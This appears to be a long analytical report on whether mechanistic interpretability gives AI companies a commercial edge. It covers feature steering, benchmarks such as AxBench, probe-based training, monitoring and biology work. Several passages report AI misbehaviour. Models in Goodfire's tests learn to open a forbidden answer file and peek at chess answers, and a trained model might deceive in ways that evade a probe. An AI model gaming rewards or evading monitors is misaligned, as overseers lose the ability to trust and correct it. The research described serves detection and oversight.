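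Nonprofits compete with these companies for researchers and attention, and sometimes for users. Transluce, a research lab in California, has published tools that describe neurons automatically and let people inspect and steer an open-weight model. EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers, has released software for training sparse autoencoders and labelling their features. It also trained Pythia, a family of open models, and published many intermediate versions of each so others could study how the models learn. Neuronpedia, the website for browsing Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, lets visitors search and test features for free.

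A nonprofit of this kind succeeds when many people use its work, but a company has to keep back something that customers will pay for. With Ember, Goodfire gave away a dictionary and kept back mainly the service around it. The free tools also limit what companies can charge, at least for work on small open-weight models, because customers can download the tools instead of paying.

The nonprofits, however, have to find grants and donations, and they can't study a closed model without its developer's consent. Transluce, a nonprofit, is one of the other three organisations working with OpenAI. In that programme, it does similar work to a venture-funded company, and both depend on OpenAI for access.

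### What the large developers say about their motives

Anthropic was paying for interpretability research long before it invested in Goodfire. As PYMNTS notes, when Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, it said it would spend part of the money on deeper research in mechanistic interpretability, but it didn't say how much.

The following month, in Goodfire's announcement, Dario Amodei gave a safety reason for backing the company. He called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he described as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly.

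He was more openly commercial a week later, in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage, especially in industries where customers highly value explanations for decisions. He added that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too.

This is the clearest statement by the head of a large AI developer that interpretability could set one company's products apart from another's. It contradicts the idea that the research gives no company an advantage. But Amodei was also trying to persuade his rivals to do more of the research, and warning them that they might lose business is a good way to get their attention. A company that cared only about its lead would have had little reason to warn them. He may have wanted the whole industry to understand its models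 and also wanted Anthropic to profit from getting there first.

Amodei's statement was about the future, and he didn't claim that customers were already choosing Anthropic's models because of interpretability. Liberal.gr's *Ο CEO της Anthropic θέλει να ανοίξει το «μαύρο κουτί»*, a Greek account of his essay, reports that he wanted Anthropic to be able to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. He thought that something like a full brain scan of a model might take five to ten years.

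Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on 26 October 2026. Because a company can be liable for misleading investors in an S-1, the document is in some ways better evidence of how it expects to make money than an essay by its chief executive. Reuters' analysis, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, quotes a warning from it that misaligned systems could do large-scale harm through "opaque or unsteerable behaviour" and erode trust. Interpretability is meant to reduce these problems. But the warning is about the danger to society, and it doesn't follow that a developer with a less opaque model would win customers from its competitors.

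*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary in the newsletter thezvi, describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI. According to the newsletter, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. None of the commentary's ten main takeaways concerns interpretability. The 318-page filing may still discuss it somewhere, but the takeaways suggest that interpretability isn't prominent in what Anthropic is telling investors about its competitive position.

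OpenAI has described its work with outside researchers as a safety measure. According to IT之家's account of the announcement, the purpose is to let independent experts assess whether its models are aligned and whether its safeguards work. The reported purchase talks are consistent with this. They took place while OpenAI was investigating the breaches, which gave it good reason to want to understand its models better, even if customers never hear about it.

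### What a high price proves

The $1.25 billion valuation and the $5 billion proposal show that some well-informed people expected interpretability to be valuable, but they don't prove that it gives companies a competitive advantage.

A rational investor could have bought shares in Goodfire at a $1.25 billion valuation while thinking that the company would probably fail. A valuation takes the price paid for a small part of a company and scales it up to the whole. If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, the investors of February 2026 bought about 12% of Goodfire for their $150 million. Venture investors expect most of their companies to disappoint and a few to make up for the losses. Ignoring the wait and any shares issued later, they would break even on average at that price if Goodfire had a 10% chance of becoming worth $12.5 billion and a 90% chance of becoming worthless.

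The investors may also be betting that Goodfire will make a lot of money from biological discoveries, or from selling the same safety tools to every AI developer. It could do either without changing which company has the best chatbot.

OpenAI's interest is similarly ambiguous. Around the time the talks became public, thezvi reported that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so $5 billion was 0.4% of its value. Suppose another serious breach would cost the company a tenth of its value, or $125 billion. Buying Goodfire would then have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of such a breach by four percentage points. On that reasoning, the purchase would have been a kind of insurance, and OpenAI might have been happy for its rivals to have the same protection, since a disaster at one developer can hurt them all.

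The field's history is another reason for caution. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into mechanistic interpretability after the early successes with features. By 2024 and 2025, researchers were finding that features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Goodfire raised its first two funding rounds during this period.

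The science is still unsettled. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because a harmless-looking neuron might do something quite different in combination with others. According to the Hindustan Times, an anonymous OpenAI employee wrote that the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". Such enthusiasm can raise a company's valuation well before anyone knows whether the result holds for the largest models.

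Sales would be better evidence than funding. If customers renewed their contracts at a known price after trying free tools and simpler methods, this would show the product was worth paying for. Evidence of a competitive edge would also have to include a developer winning business, or building a better model at the same cost, because of interpretability that its rivals didn't have.

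## Is steering a model by its features good enough to sell?

Steering is the easiest product of interpretability companies to compare with a free alternative. Anyone who wants a chatbot to be more concise can ask for that in a prompt. A company that sells steering has to show that changing a model's activations works better than prompting. If it wants a lasting advantage, it also has to keep competitors from doing the same.

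### How steering works

In symbols, the simplest form of steering changes the activation at a chosen layer like this:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Steering software usually applies this change at every token, and the remaining layers then use h′ instead of h.

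An invented example helps explain why steering too strongly ruins the text. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first tracks what the grammar requires next, the second tracks the user's question, and the third tracks the Golden Gate Bridge. Let the activation be h = (3, 4, 0) and the bridge feature's direction be d = (0, 0, 1). Language models typically rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, and here that length is 5, the length of h. Suppose only two words can come next, "bridge" and a word that fits the sentence. The fitting word's score is the sum of the first two numbers, and the score of "bridge" is the third. The model gives each word a probability proportional to e raised to its score.

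| α | h′ | h′ rescaled to length 5 | Score of the fitting word | Score of "bridge" | Probability of "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 7 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | (3, 4, 5) | (2.12, 2.83, 3.54) | 4.95 | 3.54 | 20% |
| 50 | (3, 4, 50) | (0.30, 0.40, 4.98) | 0.70 | 4.98 | 99% |

At a strength of 5, the model mentions the bridge now and then and otherwise writes normally. At 50, rescaling shrinks the numbers that represent grammar and the question to a tenth of their original size. This happens at every token, so the model writes "bridge" over and over.

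Steering at moderate strengths can also have side effects, because features overlap. In the pentagon of features that Elhage and colleagues found, adding 5 units of one feature also adds about 1.5 to the reading of each neighbouring feature.

Engineers can instead fix a feature at a chosen value c. If the sparse autoencoder currently gives the feature a strength of f, this means adding (c − f)d, provided they keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. With c = 10, a token where the feature is at 2 gets 8d, and a token where it is already at 10 gets nothing. Adding 10d everywhere would push the second token to about 20. Fixing the value prevents this overshoot, but setting it too high still does the same damage.

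### What customers could use

In May 2024 Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic called this a research demonstration and warned that the model might behave in jarring ways.

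Anthropic also invited developers to apply for a "Beta Steering API", which let their software adjust some of Claude's features. In the sign-up form, Anthropic barred them from using it in production systems or customer-facing apps, and reserved the right to end their access at any time. Claude Help Center's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026) lists nine features as of 23 April, and steering isn't among them. Anthropic may still let a few invited developers use it, but there is no sign that it became a product.

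Goodfire tried to make steering a product. Eric Ho set out the sales case in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* in November 2024. He argued that a developer can set a feature such as conciseness to any strength, whereas a prompt either asks for it or doesn't. A company with ten kinds of customers could adjust a few features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts, although it would then have ten sets of strengths to maintain. Changing a feature is also much quicker than fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples. Ho conceded that steering can't teach a model new facts, and he presented it as an addition to prompting.

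Ember followed a month later and supported a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as well as the one with 70 billion. Goodfire named the e-commerce company Rakuten and the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could save a steered variant of the model. They could also use Auto Steer, which chose which features to adjust and by how much from a short request such as "be funny". Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for the smaller model and 3.5% for the larger, some because they were harmful and others because they never activated.

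In April 2025 Goodfire called Ember its flagship platform. In February 2026 it added a notice to its older posts saying that it had deprecated the demo and the API, meaning it had retired them or soon would. It gave no reason, but too few customers may have wanted to steer a Llama model, or hosting one may have cost too much. Goodfire was also turning to custom work by then. It advertises "targeted interventions" as a function of its newer platform, Silico, so some form of steering may survive there.

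| Offer | Who could use it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Anyone | Ended after 24 hours in 2024 |
| Anthropic's Beta Steering API | Selected developers, for experiments only | Not on Anthropic's April 2026 list of previews |
| Ember's steering interface | Goodfire's customers | Deprecated in February 2026 |
| Goodfire's dictionaries for the two Llama models | Anyone | Free since January 2025 |
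| Neuronpedia's steering page | Anyone | Free |

Neither company seems to sell a general interface for steering a language model any more, but the free tools are still available. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, visitors can set a feature's strength with a slider, and users who sign in can also enter their own direction.

### Early tests

Five months after the bridge demonstration, Anthropic tested its technique in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but beyond that range its accuracy fell sharply.

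Inside the safe range, steering often worked, but its effects were hard to target. Turning an anti-abortion feature up from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%. A "gender bias awareness" feature raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The researchers had picked features by looking at the texts that activate them, but those texts don't reliably show what turning up a feature will do.

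Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% without making the answers less accurate. But in a small comparison on the two political topics, prompts were about as effective and well targeted as steering. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make specific changes.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a different problem, which Goodfire found when it steered the larger Llama model to talk like a pirate. Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy at a range of steering strengths. The style changed fully at about 0.5. At 0.6 the model got the galaxy's size wrong but most other facts right, and at 1 it got many facts wrong. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, yet the language model that graded the answers still gave a high score, because Goodfire had asked it to grade only coherence and pirate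 talk. Other tests that rely on such judges may also overstate how well steering works.

*Mind the Coherence Gap*, an outsider's test from January 2025, compares Ember's Auto Steer with a short instruction at the end of the prompt. It covers both Llama models and ten goals, such as "be professional", with 30 prompts per goal. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed the behaviour less than the instruction did. Using both together changed the behaviour most but still lowered coherence. When asked to be creative, one steered model began a story with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas", much like the repeated "bridge" above. The numbers are only a rough guide, because this was a week-long project and Goodfire updated its software afterwards.

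### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed mainly at Stanford, made the most influential comparison. The researchers took 500 concepts for each setting from the labels of Gemma Scope and tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and measured the result on five others.

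A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept (c), whether it was relevant to the instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. A zero on any question makes the overall score zero, so a model can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the user.

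| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of all four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction that another language model wrote | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the activations | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small addition to the weights | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from labelled examples | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
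| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of a dictionary feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Prompting did better than dictionary features on about 94% of concepts, counting ties as half. Even the difference in means, which takes one subtraction, beat dictionary features. The larger model was much better at following prompts, but the score for dictionary features barely changed. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but a company selling steering would have to worry that prompting, which is free, will improve with each new model.

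Dictionary features also did badly at detecting concepts in text. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.695, against 0.942 for the difference in means. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had made Gemma Scope, reported a similar result from trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes on the activations beat probes that used dictionary features, especially on kinds of requests that weren't in the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Because DeepMind tested detection, its result doesn't directly show that steering fails, but it made it harder to argue that AxBench had merely picked a task that happened to suit dictionary features badly.

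### Replies and better methods

Wu and colleagues admitted that part of the problem could be the automatic labels, which often described single words instead of broader ideas. If a label is wrong, even perfect steering will produce the wrong concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. After filtering, they kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing those features at a chosen value. On several forums, the overall score was close to the score Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, which was several times the original score for dictionary features.

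Prompting still won overall. The gap had mostly closed on the concept grade alone, so most of the remaining difference must have come from steered answers being less relevant or less fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train models to follow prompts, which makes prompting hard to match. It may be unfair to the science, but a customer has no reason to care why the cheaper method works. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production, and see its main value in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

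Their method also picks concepts that the dictionary represents well. AxBench likewise took its concepts from the dictionary's labels. A customer may want to steer by a concept that the dictionary doesn't contain.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does to the activations that steering doesn't. They ran Llama-3.2-3B with and without an instruction to flatter the user and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed some tokens a great deal and hardly touched others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard on all of them. So they let the strength depend on the activation:

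h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · d

The middle term works like a probe that sets how strongly to steer at each token. Training adjusts w, b and d until the steered model imitates a prompted one. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench and at giving models a persona. But the training examples come from prompted answers, so somebody first has to write a prompt that works, and the method mostly reproduces what a prompt can already do.

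AxBench also did not test for many kinds of damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than the better prompting method also did more damage overall. One version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept grade by 1.30 points on the larger model, but lowered scores on the normalised measures of side effects by 0.12 on average. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the intended effect often survived, but the answers were less relevant and less fluent.

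Yang and colleagues also found that directions learned from labelled examples tend to offer a better trade-off than directions that need no labelled examples, such as dictionary features. The best steering in 2026 therefore makes little use of the dictionaries on which Goodfire built Ember.

### Could it give a company an advantage?

Steering would have to beat prompting, which costs almost nothing. In *AxBench*-style tests for *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the steering prompts averaged 93 tokens. A service that handles a million requests a day would process 93 million extra tokens daily. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, they would cost $93 a day, so a customer who only wanted to replace such a prompt wouldn't pay much for steering.

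On the published evidence, steering doesn't meet this condition for general control over style and subject matter. It might still be worth paying for in narrower cases. Some customers may want a stronger effect than a prompt can produce and accept worse text in return. Others may worry about users who talk a model out of its instructions, since a user's prompt can't remove a change to the activations. In its own test, Goodfire demonstrated a version of Ember that turned up a refusal feature when it detected an attempt to get round the model's safeguards, and claimed that this didn't affect performance, speed or cost. The comparisons above used models from 2024, most of them small, so a developer could have private results showing that steering works better on a frontier model.

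Rivals can also copy the product for open-weight models, so it gives no competitive advantage there. The steering formula is public and the dictionaries behind Ember are free. A competitor can find new directions without a dictionary. Wu and colleagues used 144 short examples per concept, at less than $0.00006 each, so the data for each direction cost them less than one cent.

Closed models are different because only someone with the weights can steer them. If Anthropic sold steering for Claude, Goodfire or a university could not offer the same service. But OpenAI could use the same public methods on its own models, so steering would set the two companies apart only until both offered it. Anthropic could keep exclusive control over access to Claude, but it already has that without any interpretability research.

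A company could still invent a much better method and keep it secret. But so far the leading published methods have come with public code, and researchers in different countries have built on them quickly. Yang and most of the team work at Peking University. They used Google's open models, concepts from Neuronpedia, a test design from Stanford and training examples written by a DeepSeek model. They also included Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which Nokia's research lab in Belgium had released months earlier.

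## Does interpretability give an advantage in training, monitoring or science?

Steering competes with prompting, which costs almost nothing. The alternatives to interpretability are more expensive for training a more truthful model, checking millions of conversations for misuse, or learning something new about a disease. For these tasks, interpretability might be worth paying for even if it works no better than existing methods, as long as it is cheaper.

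### Training a model to hallucinate less

Goodfire calls its approach to training "intentional design". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. It is harder to use against hallucinations, false statements a model presents as fact, because somebody has to look up every claim. Goodfire takes the score from the model's own activations instead.

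Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested this on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. All seven of them work at Goodfire. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as history, law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, marked the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to label each one as supported or not. The team trained four probes on labels from Gemini and combined them as follows:

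1. One probe finds the places in an answer where Gemma makes a checkable claim.
2. Another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that estimate is high, the software asks Gemma, in a separate conversation, whether to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. Of the last two probes, one scores retractions and the other scores corrections. The software multiplies the score by grades for clarity and for staying on topic, and the product is the reward.

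The probes can also run after training. When they flag a claim, the model drafts 32 responses, the probes help choose the best one, and the software inserts it into the answer before the model continues.

With all of this running, the model hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. The paper breaks the reduction down, and it looks like this for every 100 false claims by the original model:

| Stage | False claims remaining |
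|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 100 |
| Trained model, with no probes running | 90 |
| Counting the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer | 55 |
| Counting the claims that the corrections themselves resolve | 42 |

In its funding announcement, Goodfire says it cut hallucinations by half "using interpretability-informed training", but most of the reduction came from monitoring the model as it wrote. A developer who took only the trained model would cut hallucinations by 10%. When the team ran the original Gemma, with no extra training, using the same probes and inserted its corrections, hallucinations fell by about 31%. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, 24.9 points of that came from the effect on later text. A model that has just retracted a claim doesn't build on it, and may become more cautious in general.

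At test time, the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were true.

The savings are more impressive. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 using Gemini with web search, whereas using probes cost about $3,800, roughly a ninetieth as much. The $3,800 covers only the scoring, not the Gemini labels Goodfire needed to make the probes, but a developer pays for those labels once and can reuse the probes at every step.

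Having Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10 costs less than using Gemini. To test this, the team generated 256 responses to each false claim and picked the best one by either Gemma's grade or the probes' score. The responses picked by the probes' score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about which corrections were good that its grades didn't reflect.

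The training had few visible side effects. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, though accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These tests may have missed some damage, because the original Gemma scored only 23.3% in the team's setup on a mathematics test where Google reports 83.8%. Repeated corrections also occasionally made the text break down.

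This is good evidence that probes can replace an expensive grader, at least for one fairly small model and one kind of question, but weaker evidence that a customer should buy the result. Goodfire tested its own method and used the same grading tools for the final test as for making the training labels, although the team also checked samples by hand. A customer would also want to know how the system compares with letting the model search the web before it answers.

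A competitor could reproduce Goodfire's training method, because the model is free to download, the reinforcement learning is standard, and Goodfire has published the probe design and training settings. A developer with a closed model could apply the method to it without Goodfire's help. The advantage is real but probably temporary, unless Goodfire keeps improving the method.

### Cheating and bad training data

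Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a second training method, which Goodfire unveiled on 5 November 2026. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, one of Goodfire's investors.

Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. When Goodfire used a probe to penalise activity associated with cheating, the models almost never opened it. Goodfire then gave both groups chess problems. The models trained in the ordinary way looked at the answers 99% of the time. The penalised models did so less than 1% of the time, although the penalty had applied only to mathematics.

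The chess result is more interesting because a developer can't anticipate every way of cheating. For the mathematics puzzles, it would have been much simpler to log access to the file and penalise it. A probe becomes valuable when cheating leaves no such record. Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make them easier to train this way. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told TIME that the method "could be a breakthrough", but that its usefulness would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human work of finding and interpreting the internal patterns.

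Goodfire has also tried to catch problems before training by examining the data. In preference training, a developer shows a model better and worse answers to the same question, and the model can pick up unintended habits. Suppose 500 of 100,000 pairs of answers favour flattery. The developer would normally train the model, notice the flattery, guess which data caused it, and retrain, repeating the last two steps until a guess was right. If each run costs $50,000 and the third guess is right, a tool that found those 500 pairs in advance would have saved $150,000.

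Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute in Seattle, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had done something like this with the institute's open training materials. Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples and tested fixes that preserved broader gains in ability. Ai2 has an interest in this account because it shows that open materials are useful. To establish a commercial advantage, Goodfire would have to beat a cheap alternative, such as having a language model read all the pairs and flag suspicious ones. For now, the advantage is largely unproven. Because Ai2's materials are open, other researchers can try their own methods on the same data and compare results.

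### Does training on a signal spoil it?

Many safety researchers would object to these training methods even if they worked perfectly in tests. Suppose a probe detects deception and training penalises the model whenever the probe activates. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by deceiving people in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe doesn't activate in either case, so the developer can no longer use it to tell them apart. Booth reports that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

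In its hallucination work, Goodfire tries to keep the model being trained from evading the probes by running them on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore raise its score only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations. Prasad and colleagues found that the scoring probes still worked equally well on the original model and the trained one. They concluded that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but conceded that this might change with more training.

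The frozen copy doesn't rule out wrong text that scores well. Two other experiments show that an accurate signal can still be a bad training target. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. In their subtitle, they attribute the outcome to the design of the reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that every version of the method would fail.

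*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used dictionary features associated with success to choose among possible movements for a robot controlled by a model. The chosen movements scored much higher on those features than randomly chosen movements, but the robot did not succeed more often. No training took place, so the model could not have learned to evade the features. Presumably the features were correlated with success but did not cause it.

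A developer could train on some probes and keep others only for checking. Goodfire describes interpretability as a possible "test set" for behaviour, meaning a check on material not used in training. But two probes for the same concept may detect much the same pattern, so training on one could make the other unreliable too.

Fel responds that a pattern which moves isn't necessarily lost. In Goodfire's November experiments, recalibrating the probe could make a pattern detectable again, and where that failed, more sophisticated statistical tools could sometimes find it. But recalibration requires fresh examples of the behaviour, which are easy to get when cheating means opening a file and hard to get when the developer was relying on the probe to discover the cheating. Tom McGrath of Goodfire also treats the loss of monitoring as a problem the company may still have to solve. The frozen copy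 seems to make training on probes safer, but nobody has tested it on a frontier model with a strong incentive to evade the probe.

### Monitoring deployed models

Interpretability has its clearest practical use in monitoring, because probes need so little computation. The model has already computed the activations, so a linear probe on a layer with 4,000 numbers needs only about 4,000 multiplications per token. A separate language model with 12 billion parameters needs roughly 12 billion per token to read the same conversation. The post *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that probes reduce the computation about a million-fold.

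The post also gives examples of the accuracy lost in exchange for these savings. One probe classified a remark about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". Jokes about serious subjects made the probe less likely to flag a text. Probes and language models detected different things, so using both in sequence worked better than using either alone.

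The best-documented commercial use is at Rakuten, one of Ember's early users. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which Goodfire and Rakuten wrote together, describes probes that detect personal information, such as names and addresses, for Rakuten's AI agents. The probes performed about as well as a language model acting as judge, at a far lower cost. The results also partly restore the case for sparse autoencoders, because probes that read their features generalised much better than other probes from artificial training examples to real data. DeepMind, however, had found that ordinary probes generalised better at detecting harmful intent. Sparse autoencoder features may therefore be worth having for some monitoring tasks and not for others, and a customer would have to test them to find out.

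Goodfire's newer service monitors hosted models. The available figures for it are second-hand, from October 2026 press reports about Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. An early report said that the monitor caught 94% of bad sessions and raised false alarms on 8.7% of good ones. A later one gave 93% and 5.5%. The difference could come from using the same probes with a higher alarm threshold, which would lower both rates, or from an updated monitor or a different set of test sessions.

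Both sets of figures look excellent until one considers how rare misuse is. If 100 out of 10,000 sessions are bad, the monitor would produce these alarms:

| | Early figures | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions caught | 94 | 93 |
| Good sessions flagged by mistake | 861 | 545 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 9.8% | 14.6% |

The later version misses one more bad session but flags more than 300 fewer innocent users. About six out of seven alarms would still be false, so a provider could hardly close an account because of an alarm alone.

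A second check makes monitoring with probes much more useful. Suppose a language model rereads only the sessions the probes flagged, confirming 95% of the bad ones and wrongly confirming 5% of the good ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probes' mistakes, applying this check to the earlier figures leaves 89 true alarms and 43 false ones, so about two-thirds are true. The second check can't recover the six bad sessions that the probes missed.

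According to the early report, checking 1,500 sessions with the probe cost $51, against $233 for the method Goodfire compared it with. If the provider then ran the more expensive method on only the flagged sessions, it would pay about another $22 and still save more than two-thirds. The saving is far smaller than a million-fold, perhaps because the price includes much more than the probe's arithmetic.

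None of this depends on Goodfire keeping its methods secret. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains how Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that work on short prompts can fail on long ones, so the team designed new kinds that handle both. The team also had to train the probes on varied examples before they worked reliably in long conversations and against deliberate attempts to fool them. Pairing probes with a language model gave the best accuracy at a low cost, and Google now uses such probes in publicly available versions of Gemini.

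Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails, according to Booth. OpenAI's *investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders* reports that combining probes with a direct question to a language model works better than either method alone, though asking the question requires more computation. So three rival developers have deployed or published a version of the same idea.

Several organisations have independently found that monitoring with interpretability costs less than having a language model read everything, which makes this one of the best-established findings in commercial interpretability. But it gives none of the big developers an obvious lead over the others, since each can build its own monitors. Goodfire's natural customers are companies such as Rakuten, or providers that host open-weight models and have no interpretability team. They pay Goodfire to do the engineering and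 save them time. A competitor with similar staff could offer the same service, but it would need good examples of misuse to train on, and those may be harder to obtain than the method.

### Scientific discovery

Models trained on biological data can predict things that scientists can't yet explain. If a model distinguishes patients from healthy people unusually well, it may have learned something biologists don't know. Interpretability researchers look for the features behind such predictions, compare them with known biology, and treat any that don't match as possible discoveries.

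The idea first worked in chess. Goodfire cites research by McGrath and others that extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to a grandmaster. A claim about a disease takes much longer to check than a new chess idea, which a player can test in a game the same day.

Goodfire's most prominent scientific result is a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers (measurable signs of the disease), which it announced with Prima Mente in January 2026. Prima Mente's model learns from epigenetic marks, which are chemical marks on DNA that influence which genes are active. Goodfire calls the discovery the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

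An explanation of how a model identifies Alzheimer's is not yet a medical test. A model can pick up on the patients' ages, or on how one hospital stored its samples, and interpretability would reveal that pattern too. Other researchers would have to find the same markers in new patients at different hospitals, and the markers would have to provide information beyond the blood tests and brain scans doctors already use. Researchers can also look for biomarkers more cheaply by comparing patients with healthy people using ordinary statistics. Interpretability contributes most if it leads researchers to a pattern they wouldn't have thought to test.

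The work on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, is older and its claims are vaguer. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quotes Patrick Hsu praising Goodfire's tools, but he was a partner speaking in a funding announcement, and he doesn't name any of the new biological concepts. In August 2025 Goodfire published *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, which reports finding the map of how species are related inside the model. Biologists had already worked out most of that map by other means, so the result is a good test of whether the tools work but doesn't by itself tell biologists much that is new.

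Goodfire has so far announced mostly aims, rather than findings, from its work with the Mayo Clinic. It says the partners hope to discover new biomarkers and to identify spurious correlations, misleading patterns that make a medical model unreliable. Identifying spurious correlations may have more immediate commercial value, because a hospital that learns its model relies on a quirk of one scanner can fix the model now, whereas a new biomarker needs years of trials. In early tests, the November training method could discourage medical-image models from relying on such misleading clues.

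In science, the advantage is still mainly a claim. The Alzheimer's finding is the most specific example, and it would be convincing if independent groups confirmed it. How easily a competitor could repeat the work depends more on access to the biological model than on the interpretability. The Arc Institute has released Evo 2's weights, so any laboratory with enough computing power can search it for features. A competitor would need access to Prima Mente's model and comparable patient samples to repeat the Alzheimer's study from the beginning, but only the samples to test the published markers.

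## What do companies keep private, and what do they still publish?

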